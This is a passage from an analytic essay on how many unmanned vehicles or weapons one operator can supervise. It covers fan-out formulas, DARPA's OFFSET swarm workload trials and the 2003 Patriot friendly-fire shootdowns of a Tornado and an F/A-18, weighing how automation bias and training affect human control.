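| Operator has not noticed the problem | 264 seconds | −0.89 |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. More automation significantly reduced interaction waiting but had no clear overall effect on unnoticed waiting (p = .144). This makes sense because software that fires on schedule saves the operator from forgetting to fire, but does not correct a schedule that has become wrong. For an abort, failing to notice is the worst of the three causes of waiting, because an operator with a queue at least knows there are more aircraft to check.

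A missed target both added 30 seconds of waiting and lowered the score, so part of the strong correlation between waiting and the score comes from how they were calculated. The 2005 report also counted waiting as unnoticed whenever it fit neither of the other two descriptions, so an operator who had deliberately given up on an aircraft could appear to be unaware of it.

Some overloaded operators ignored part of their task. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets before sending two aircraft home. Two cases can't establish which strategy is better. Ignoring part of a task is often sensible when the worst result is a missed target, but it is a poor strategy when weapons are already in flight.

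The finding that super active users had the best grasp of the current situation has a similar problem. The researchers again used chat questions to measure situation awareness, but Mitchell and colleagues dropped the answers because they did not match observers' ratings, and reported the ratings instead. Those ratings were partly based on waiting time and missed targets, so they are not independent evidence of what people understood. The later paper on scheduling strategies gives the same p-values but attributes them to the chat questions. I put little weight on this finding until someone explains the discrepancy.

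### Fan-out, with and without waiting

The basic formula for fan-out comes from research on ground robots. Suppose a vehicle needs the operator's attention for a time IT, the interaction time. The operator can then leave it alone for a time NT, the neglect time, before its performance becomes unacceptable. During that gap the operator can attend to other vehicles, and NT ÷ IT of them fit into it. Adding the first vehicle gives

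FO = NT ÷ IT + 1.

If neglect time (NT) is 180 seconds and interaction time (IT) is 20 seconds, the operator can attend to nine other vehicles before returning to the first, so fan-out is 10. This is an ideal limit, because an operator with ten such vehicles would be working for all 200 seconds of each cycle, with no time to rest, hesitate or look at anything else. The 70 per cent utilisation threshold from the Tomahawk work would alone reduce the number to seven.

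Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time, WT, to the time each vehicle needs:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

Here WT is the time an aircraft spends waiting in a queue or waiting for the operator to notice its problem. It excludes waiting during an interaction, which IT already includes. With 40 seconds of WT, the example becomes 180 ÷ 60 + 1, and fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

| Waiting per cycle | Fan-out when NT = 180 s and IT = 20 s |
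|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 7 |
| 20 seconds | 5.5 |
| 40 seconds | 4 |
| 70 seconds | 3 |

The first few seconds of waiting reduce fan-out the most. Ten seconds of waiting lowers it by three vehicles, but going from 40 seconds to 70 lowers it by only one more. According to the formula, with 40 seconds of waiting, a faster interface that halves the interaction time would raise fan-out only from 4 to 4.6, while halving the waiting would raise it to 5.5.

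Cummings and Mitchell put the data from the harder session into both formulas. The formula that included waiting gave capacity estimates 36 to 67 per cent lower than the one that did not, depending on the display. The smallest fall, 36 per cent, was for the super active display, and unnoticed problems caused it even though the software armed and fired by itself and the operator only had to replan and veto. Users of the active display were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

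I find the second formula useful as a warning but less convincing as a derivation. It counts the time vehicles spend waiting as time the operator is busy, which is often wrong. In the example with four vehicles, the operator is busy for 80 seconds of each 240-second cycle, a third of the time. The vehicles are waiting because the operator's attention is in the wrong place, and adding WT to IT penalises that. Cummings and Mitchell defend the addition by arguing that a waiting vehicle is below standard and should be receiving attention. They describe the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a prediction.

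Waiting also depends on the number of vehicles, since a single aircraft never queues behind another but ten could queue a great deal. The experiment always used four, so waiting times with six or eight would have to be measured separately.

Both formulas assume that the vehicles are identical and independent, so each needs the same kind of attention and none affects the others. In a real strike, one attack may depend on the result of another, and a delay to one weapon may disrupt the rest. The formulas also use average times and assume that the operator solves one complex problem at a time. IT includes the time an operator takes to remember what an aircraft was doing after looking away from it, but the researchers could not measure that time separately.

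The harm done by a second of waiting also varies. Mitchell and colleagues did not try to quantify it, and noted that waiting often does no measurable harm until a particular failure, such as a bomb on the wrong target, makes the harm severe. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue that measures for a team of this kind should include the system's key performance parameters and identify the limitations of the team's members. For an armed system, one of those parameters should surely be how often the operator stops an attack that needs stopping, which fan-out does not measure.

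In other experiments, estimates of how many aircraft one operator can control rise with the amount of automation. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compared earlier studies and found that operators could control one or two aircraft with little automation for navigation or mission management, and four or five with some automated navigation and software that proposed actions for approval. Capacity reached 8 to 12 only with much more automation, including some veto control. This pattern is rough, because the review assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies designed for other purposes.

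The same review describes a model of the armed-aircraft mission that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. In that model, the best number was between two and four aircraft, and performance fell significantly beyond about five. This concept of capacity differs from the fan-out formula because adding a vehicle can make the whole mission worse before the operator runs out of time. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, built their model around the same pattern, in which each extra vehicle adds less to the mission than the one before and eventually makes it worse.

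Even four may be too many in some settings. Rebensky and colleagues cite a 2011 simulation by Schneider and others in which one person controlled four vehicles on a surveillance mission. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, even though the setting was benign. I think four or five armed aircraft per operator is a generous estimate if the operator is expected to catch mistakes. That is still far fewer than the hundred robots that one person supervised in later trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

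### Twelve weapons in one minute

Fan-out is particularly misleading for aborts because the checks can all come due at once. Suppose each weapon flies for ten minutes and needs one 15-second check before it arrives. Neglect time (NT) is then 585 seconds and interaction time (IT) is 15 seconds, so the basic formula gives a fan-out of 40.

Now suppose 12 of these weapons arrive within 60 seconds, and that the operator has to make each check in that final minute for it to be current. One operator can check

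60 ÷ 15 = 4 weapons.

The other eight weapons arrive without a final check. If the operator needs another five seconds to work out what each new picture shows, he or she can check only three. Three operators could check all 12 at 15 seconds each, provided they never checked the same weapon twice.

The arithmetic behind the figure of 40 is correct, but it assumes that demands for attention are spread evenly over the ten minutes, which is false when several arrive at once. Adding an average waiting time doesn't fix this, because averaging in nine quiet minutes would hide the busy one.

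A single operator could start two minutes earlier and check all 12. But if the weapons arrived at even intervals, the first check would be nearly two minutes old when its weapon arrived, and a bus could have pulled up in the meantime. Spreading the arrivals over three minutes would let the operator make each check shortly before the weapon arrived, although commanders may have reasons to want the attacks close together. They should choose the spacing before launch, because people in the MIT experiment who tried to rearrange a busy schedule during the mission made things worse.

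Software could also choose which four weapons the operator checks. If civilians are near one of the 12 targets and the operator picks four weapons at random, the chance of checking the right one is one in three. A program that put doubtful cases first would improve those odds, but only if it could detect what made a case doubtful. Otherwise, the operator would spend the whole minute checking the wrong four.

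### Letting operators adjust the planner's goals

With the active display, people had to repair a schedule one clash at a time. Alternatively, the operator can decide what matters most and let the software work out the schedule. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, using a planner whose goals people could change during a mission.

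An automated planner compares possible plans by scoring each with a formula called an objective function. The formula might reward finding new targets and penalise long journeys, with a weight for each. Designers usually fix the weights in advance, so if priorities change during the mission, the planner will keep producing plans that suit the old priorities. An operator who cannot see the weights may not understand why.

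In the simulation, one person supervised two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for targets and followed the hostile ones. The planner assigned tasks and proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. Only the operator could identify a target or approve a weapon launch. The operator therefore had approval control over each attack and shared control over the plan.

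One version let operators choose a single goal for the planner, and another let them select any combination of equally weighted goals. Operators rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine goals. They also had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity, and they changed the planner's goals less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly between versions.

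The reduction in changes is notable given the 27 requests for delays in the earlier experiment. An operator who can select only one goal has to make another change to address anything else that matters. Selecting several goals at once removes some of that work. However, nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the two experiments, which used different missions and software.

The lack of a significant difference in performance may mean that operators gained awareness and spare capacity without harming the mission, and both could help when something unexpected happened. It may also mean that operators only felt they were doing better. I lean towards the first interpretation because the benefits included more than people's opinions of themselves. Still, a result that is not significant does not prove that the two versions are equally good, and spare capacity helps with aborts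 only if operators use it to watch for reasons to abort.

Clare and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for several drones before launch. Some displays let them change the weights on five factors: the value of the targets, risk, distance, time and the share of missiles used. The instructions asked people to prioritise target value and time. The plans that did best on those two factors came from a display that did not let people change the weights, but people preferred the display that gave them the most control.

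The participants may not have been planning badly. In discussions afterwards, they said that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered factors besides value and time. If a person's goals differ from the planner's, a score based on the planner's goals will make the person's intervention look harmful, whether or not the person was right. With only six participants, the experiment can't show how often they were right. It does show that somebody has to decide whose goals to use before judging one division of planning better than another.

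Operators can adjust weights only for the factors that the designers included, and the same limit applies to the Tomahawk ranking. If another factor mattered, operators in the experiment by Clare and colleagues could still refuse to approve the launch.

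## DARPA trials of one person supervising a hundred robots

Most experiments so far put the limit for one operator between four and 12 vehicles. DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which began in 2017, aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. The robots were unarmed. The last exercise took place in a mock town on the army base at Fort Campbell (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*, 2021). Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, said he wanted a single operator working alongside a swarm commander, rather than 100 to 250 soldiers running around with joysticks, heads down (quoted in MilitaryLeak, *US Army 101st Airborne Division Hosts Final Field Experiment for Large-Scale Drone*, 2021).

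Two contractors built systems for the programme. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT, and that team's final exercise produced the main evidence on workload. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!", and their data also show when the supervisor had too much to do.

### Ordering a search, not steering a drone

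The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town from above. The team wrote a mission plan before each shift. The commander started the plan's phases one at a time and could also order individual "tactics", such as searching the outside of a building.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that searching a building takes five drones: four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander picks the building, a central program called the dispatcher picks the nearest free drones with the right cameras, and each drone plans its own route. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

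Software did most of the matching of vehicles to tasks, while people decided what to search and when. The commander could still choose particular vehicles for a task, but this took longer.

Many other people were involved, including safety spotters in the field and people who changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Simulated enemies could disable a robot by Bluetooth, so someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones. One colleague told the commander which tactics to order, so even at the high level, the commander did not make every choice.

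Northrop Grumman led the other team. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user, the "swarm operator", controlled 174 vehicles at the same exercise. A separate commander set the mission and changed the plan, a health engineer dealt with the network and faulty robots, and a field operations officer ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff. Including all these people, there were 13 to 15 vehicles per person.

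Many of the support staff were there because the batteries were small and the tests had to be safe, so a mature system might need fewer. But the control room was also divided into roles, and Taranta and colleagues say that each role matched the amount of responsibility one person could handle without overload. The figure of 174 vehicles therefore applies to an operator who had handed the mission plan and the broken robots to someone else.

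### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that recorded speech, and a noise meter. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual effort using an average from an existing model. They combined the five estimates into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and counted 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commander also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

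Over 12 shifts, this produced 12,181 usable scores, of which 377 reached the overload threshold. The paper gives the share as 3.2 per cent, although 377 ÷ 12,181 is 3.1 per cent. At five seconds each, the 377 scores represent about 31 minutes of overload in just under 17 hours. Two people took turns as commander, and the shifts differed a lot.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Scores in overload |
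|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 14th, 08:00 | First | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16th, 10:00 | Second | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 12:00 | Second | 30 to 125 for most of the shift, real or simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 17th, 14:00 | First | 31 real | 0 of 757 |
| 18th, 13:30 | Both; scores for the first only | 140 real, later 50 simulated as well | 0 of 1,046 |

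The number of vehicles explains little of the overload. The first commander's worst shift had only 26 simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room because of rain. Three days later, the same commander had about 90 real vehicles and almost no overload. The comparison is rough because the researchers had no speech recordings from the hotel and used an average instead.

On 16 November, distinguished visitors came to watch, and the team planned to launch everything at once. The second commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. During those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of scores indicated overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards.

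Much of the extra work came from vehicles that had not behaved as planned. Drones blocked one another's routes near the launch area, and the commander ordered new tactics to get them moving. The shift's highest score, 70, came while the commander was working out which drones were still stuck, and whether those flying home had finished their searches or been disabled. A later overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to find out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed batteries.

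The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the mobile network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, which had gusts of 28 miles per hour, real drones began falling out of the sky just after launch. The display was not receiving their positions, and the commander could not start recalling them until about six minutes after the mission began.

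A commander kept missions going with roughly a hundred vehicles, and most workload scores were in the normal range. But overload was concentrated in the busy launch and periods when something had gone wrong, which is when a supervisor is most needed. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says workload estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". A few minutes of overload may not matter much in a building search, but it matters a great deal if an attack has to be called off during that time.

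The 3 per cent figure is also imprecise. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which made the commander's physical effort look greater than it was. Visual effort was scored as a fixed average that could not rise when the display got busy, so the scores could have missed some overload. The figure also depends heavily on the overload threshold of 60, which came from laboratory work. If the scores on 16 November followed a bell curve, a threshold of 55 would have put roughly a quarter of them in overload.

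The second commander deployed 103 different vehicles on 16 November, but over two hours, and some were simulated. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system, but none of the single-commander shifts that Adams and colleagues list had as many as 130 real vehicles. The shift with 140 had two commanders, who split the area. One felt that sharing the work reduced the load, and the other felt that it increased it.

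Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Their results show that the job is possible, but not how many trained soldiers could do it, and the 12 shifts they shared are not 12 independent tests. During the shift on 17 November, the second commander fixed a fault in the display while using it, which an ordinary operator could hardly be expected to do. Adams and colleagues also judged the missions successful without scoring the commanders' mistakes, so it is unknown whether decisions got worse during overload. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can supervise so many, which is fair for these two people and this task but too strong as a general rule.

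### When the swarm changes size

Swarms in the field rarely stay the same size. At Fort Campbell, simulated enemies disabled many vehicles within minutes of launch, and the team later revived the vehicles and sent them out again. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. The researchers, from the universities of Southampton and Nottingham, recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

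In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm either stayed the same size or changed by two drones from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by up to 16. The researchers compared each result with results from clips in which the swarm was the same size but had not changed since the previous clip.

After a small reduction in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload as high as in the unchanged case, or higher. For example, 14 drones felt like more work to someone who had just watched 16. Small increases had the opposite effect. These differences shrank as the changes got bigger and disappeared at a change of eight drones. At that point accuracy began to change, falling after an increase and improving slightly after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes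 people start afresh, while after a small one the effort of the previous clip carries over.

These findings are tentative because each type of change in the second study produced only 54 answers, so a difference of several percentage points could easily be chance, and the researchers had not set out to test the effect on accuracy. Participants also only monitored the drones, without giving them orders or dealing with faults, and software could often flag a missing drone by itself. Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

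A commander who loses a few vehicles may not have a lighter workload right away, so it would be risky for planners to give that person a new task on the assumption that a smaller swarm has freed up attention.

### Do group commands make numbers irrelevant?

Supporters of group commands argue that the size of a swarm need not matter to its operator. Taranta and colleagues reason that if an operator commands each robot separately, effort rises in proportion to the number of robots. It can rise faster if the robots have to coordinate, as when one person steers two robots pushing the same box and has to keep switching between them. But if the operator gives one command to a whole group and software works out the details, effort can stay nearly constant.

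*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, describes experiments in which neither the number of instructions nor the operator's workload changed significantly with the size of the swarm, as long as people controlled the swarm as a whole. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), which draws on OFFSET's third field exercise, makes a similar claim for a method in which the user marks areas of interest and the robots divide up the search, though the researchers had not yet tested the user's mental load.

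The reply is that exceptions still arrive one vehicle at a time. A robot gets stuck, reports something odd or stops answering, and a command to the group does not fix it. Both sides' points fit into one sum:

operator's time = (group commands × time per command) + (vehicles × exceptions per vehicle × time per exception).

Only the time spent on individual vehicles grows with the swarm, so group commands raise the limit on its size without removing it. In an invented example, an operator gives 20 group commands an hour, each vehicle needs individual attention once every two hours, and every command or exception takes 30 seconds. With 100 vehicles, the operator is busy for 35 minutes an hour, which is 58 per cent utilisation. With 200, the operator is busy for all 60 minutes. An operator with 250 vehicles would stay below the 70 per cent threshold from the Tomahawk work only if each vehicle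 needed attention no more than about once every four hours.

The OFFSET commanders' accounts fit the reply well. The first commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It sometimes mixed real drones with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety spotters, so the commander had to pick vehicles individually. One of the two commanders said that in such periods they could not "split attention to focus on any higher level tasks". Northrop's team had a health engineer for much the same reason. In *HECTOR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a fleet of 80 robots that takes group tasks from an operator. They also warn that falling back on direct control scales poorly as a fleet grows.

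But exceptions sometimes occur together. When the wind brought down drones of one model, the sensible order was to recall every drone of that model, and a group command suits that well. Whether the number of robots matters therefore depends on how many exceptions software can resolve or combine, which has to be measured for each system. On present evidence, the claim that numbers become irrelevant holds only while the automation is working.

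### From searching buildings to attacking targets

The OFFSET results apply best to the parts of a strike that resemble a search. One person can probably launch many weapons, send them to an area and recall them, while software chooses the vehicles and routes. The lesson about overload also applies, because armed drones would lose contact, block one another and run low on power too.

The trials' results on identification do not apply to real targets, because printed codes stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a code looked up its meaning in a table. Adams and colleagues accept that recognizing real people and objects would produce more errors and could add to the commander's workload. Live video might help a person check, but in earlier exercises the team found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact.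 The commanders therefore never had to look at a person on a screen and decide whether that person was a lawful target.

Commanding drones as a group only partly reduces the work of authorising attacks. An operator can order a group to attack whatever it finds in a street as easily as order it to search the street, but that order authorises an area, not particular targets. If each target needs its own judgement, the work grows with the number of targets, however many drones a single command can move. An operator sending a hundred drones against three known targets could still have time to consider each target carefully, but could not do so if the drones were sent to find their own targets.

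Delayed data affects aborts most. The first commander recalled that the team kept giving orders while position data was at least half a minute late, and said, "We were flying blind." In the hypothetical strike at the start, a picture delay of 30 seconds instead of two would cut the operator's time to notice the bus from 32 seconds to four.

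## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Unlike the commanders at Fort Campbell, the crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, had to decide whether to fire at real targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 they shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that campaign. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, so 18 per cent were friendly fire. Hawley, a psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of why the operators made these mistakes.

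The crews had nine enemy missiles to deal with in about 30 days and watched a screen the rest of the time, so they did not have too many weapons to manage. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

### Who decided what

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two people run engagements. A battalion command post directs several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the software starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The software then compares the track with stored criteria and labels it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile.

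*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two Patriot engagement modes. Semi-automatic mode is a form of approval control, in which the software identifies and ranks threats and a person orders each engagement. Automatic mode is veto control. In both modes, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when people would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is cluttered and misidentifying an object is far more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, that changed after crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to take part in each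 step. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot units in 2003 were deployed to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a friendly aircraft was in danger mainly if the system mistook it for a missile. In practice, identifying the object was the first decision in the engagement and nearly determined all the others.

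### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio queries. Ground crew tested the system before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Crews had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

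The Patriot battery below was watching for ballistic missiles. It was largely cut off from other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding air traffic. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but its equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted type, was working.

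At about 02:48 local time, the Tornado began to descend towards the base, and its flight path now met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew launched. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The inquiry found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed the battery to fire in self-defence.

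The inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the software labelled it a missile. A minute might be long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see, but ten seconds is barely enough to accept or reject the label.

The inquiry judged that the software would have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a real missile.

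It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. Hawley implies that automatic mode was in general use. But according to the inquiry, the crew decided to fire and then launched. Kahn and colleagues also report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. The Tornado shootdown therefore looks more like a failure of approval control than of veto control.

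### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the software in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. This in effect added an approval step to a system under veto control.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. More than 1,000 aircraft were over Iraq every day. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

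In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newer missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and this one found White's aircraft where the ballistic missile should have been.

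US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

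So either the command post fired unintentionally, or it fired deliberately at something it believed was a missile. Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but this account of the order dates from 14 years after the event. Central Command's summary came from the official investigation but did not explain why operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of these accidents.

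The two accounts suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, the improvised safeguard failed because preparing to fire and approving the shot had become the same action. Approval then needs a separate action used for nothing else, especially when the people giving the order did not set the mode.

If Central Command is right, the operators put too much weight on the agreement between batteries. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile one time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same object one time in 10,000. But if the same thing misleads both batteries, both could be wrong close to one time in 100, and the second report adds almost no evidence. A crew hearing two matching reports within seconds cannot easily tell whether the errors are independent.

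The operators also had a last chance to abort after launch. An Army board decided they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unfair and called it hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

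Two of the Patriot units' 11 engagements during the campaign were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the units shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The error rate was high per engagement but very low per flight because enemy missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one.

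A crew looking at a missile warning needs to know how often these warnings are false. The table shows this for nine real missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, assuming the software detects every real missile. The error rates are invented, except the one in the second row, which matches the number of aircraft lost.

| Friendly flights the software labels as missiles | False warnings | Share of all warnings that are false |
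|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

Even if software labelled 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, about four in five of its warnings would be wrong. The true error rate may have been higher than the second row suggests, because crews could have ignored other false warnings that went unreported. Several batteries could also detect the same flight, and the Board estimated that there could have been millions of opportunities for a mistake.

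In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, nearly all of the same software's warnings would be true. The Board considered that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, suited that kind of war but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. The same software can therefore be reliable enough to fire by itself in one war but not in another.

### Software, transponder, training or culture

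Investigators disagreed more about which causes of the Tornado shootdown to stress than about what had happened. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command said the failure of the aircraft's transponder led Patriot to misidentify it, and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the US Army used it. Presenting the inquiry's findings to Parliament, Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

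The inquiry accepted that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the engagement. But a system that depends on a reply from every friendly aircraft needs transponders that almost never fail, and the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises. The inquiry also thought the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power, a Mode 1 query might have gone unanswered too. Transponder failure does not explain the loss of the F/A-18, since neither public account of it mentions an IFF failure.

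The two accidents involved different classification errors. The Tornado met criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought these should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley, the software tracked something that wasn't there. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected the problem and that operators' training and procedures never included the warnings.

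Training is hard to separate from software because a crew can't compensate for a weakness that nobody has told them about. Patriot crews practised set routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions in the control van and the command post. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews with such limited preparation.

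The Army's culture also encouraged crews to trust Patriot. The British inquiry found that the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and Hawley's account of the American findings uses almost the same words. This agreement is persuasive, although the British and American investigators shared information, so their findings were not entirely independent. Hawley traces the trust to the 1991 war, after which the Army was very pleased with Patriot's performance. The crews' trust was automation bias of the kind seen in the laboratory experiments, but in this case the Army had taught it to them.

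A working transponder, tighter criteria or a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado on its own. Asking which failures will recur is therefore more useful than asking which one was the real cause. Transponders will keep breaking and software will keep encountering objects its designers did not foresee, so much depends on whether the crew can tell when something is wrong.

### Is a poorly trained crew the same as no crew?

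Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may formally have the power to decide, but people who can't tell a false track from a real one can only accept the system's label, so the same missiles would be launched without them. Hawley adds that officials had long required "positive human control" of such weapons without defining it, and that in practice having someone at the controls was often enough to meet the requirement.

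Much in the British inquiry supports this. The crew fired once the track met the criteria, as an automatic system would have. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered too little about threats specific to Iraq or about false alarms.

But the inquiry also described the crew as "fully trained", which seems to contradict Hawley. The crew had probably completed all the training the Army required, and the Army required the wrong things. This explanation is reasonable, but if every bad outcome counts as evidence of inadequate training, nothing could prove Hawley wrong.

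Better training could have taught the crew that the missile criteria were very broad and that a silent transponder may be broken. Knowing this, they might have held fire a little longer, which by the inquiry's reasoning would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. But training could not have delivered their communications equipment, loaded the missing codes or repaired the transponder. And if they really had less than ten seconds, even an expert crew might have fired. Hawley's argument explains part of the Tornado loss, but the crew's isolation also mattered.

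If crews even occasionally overruled the system, and were right to, then it was not fully automated in practice. The public accounts give the number of launches but not the number of times a crew saw a warning and decided not to fire, so nobody can say how much the crews' judgement contributed.

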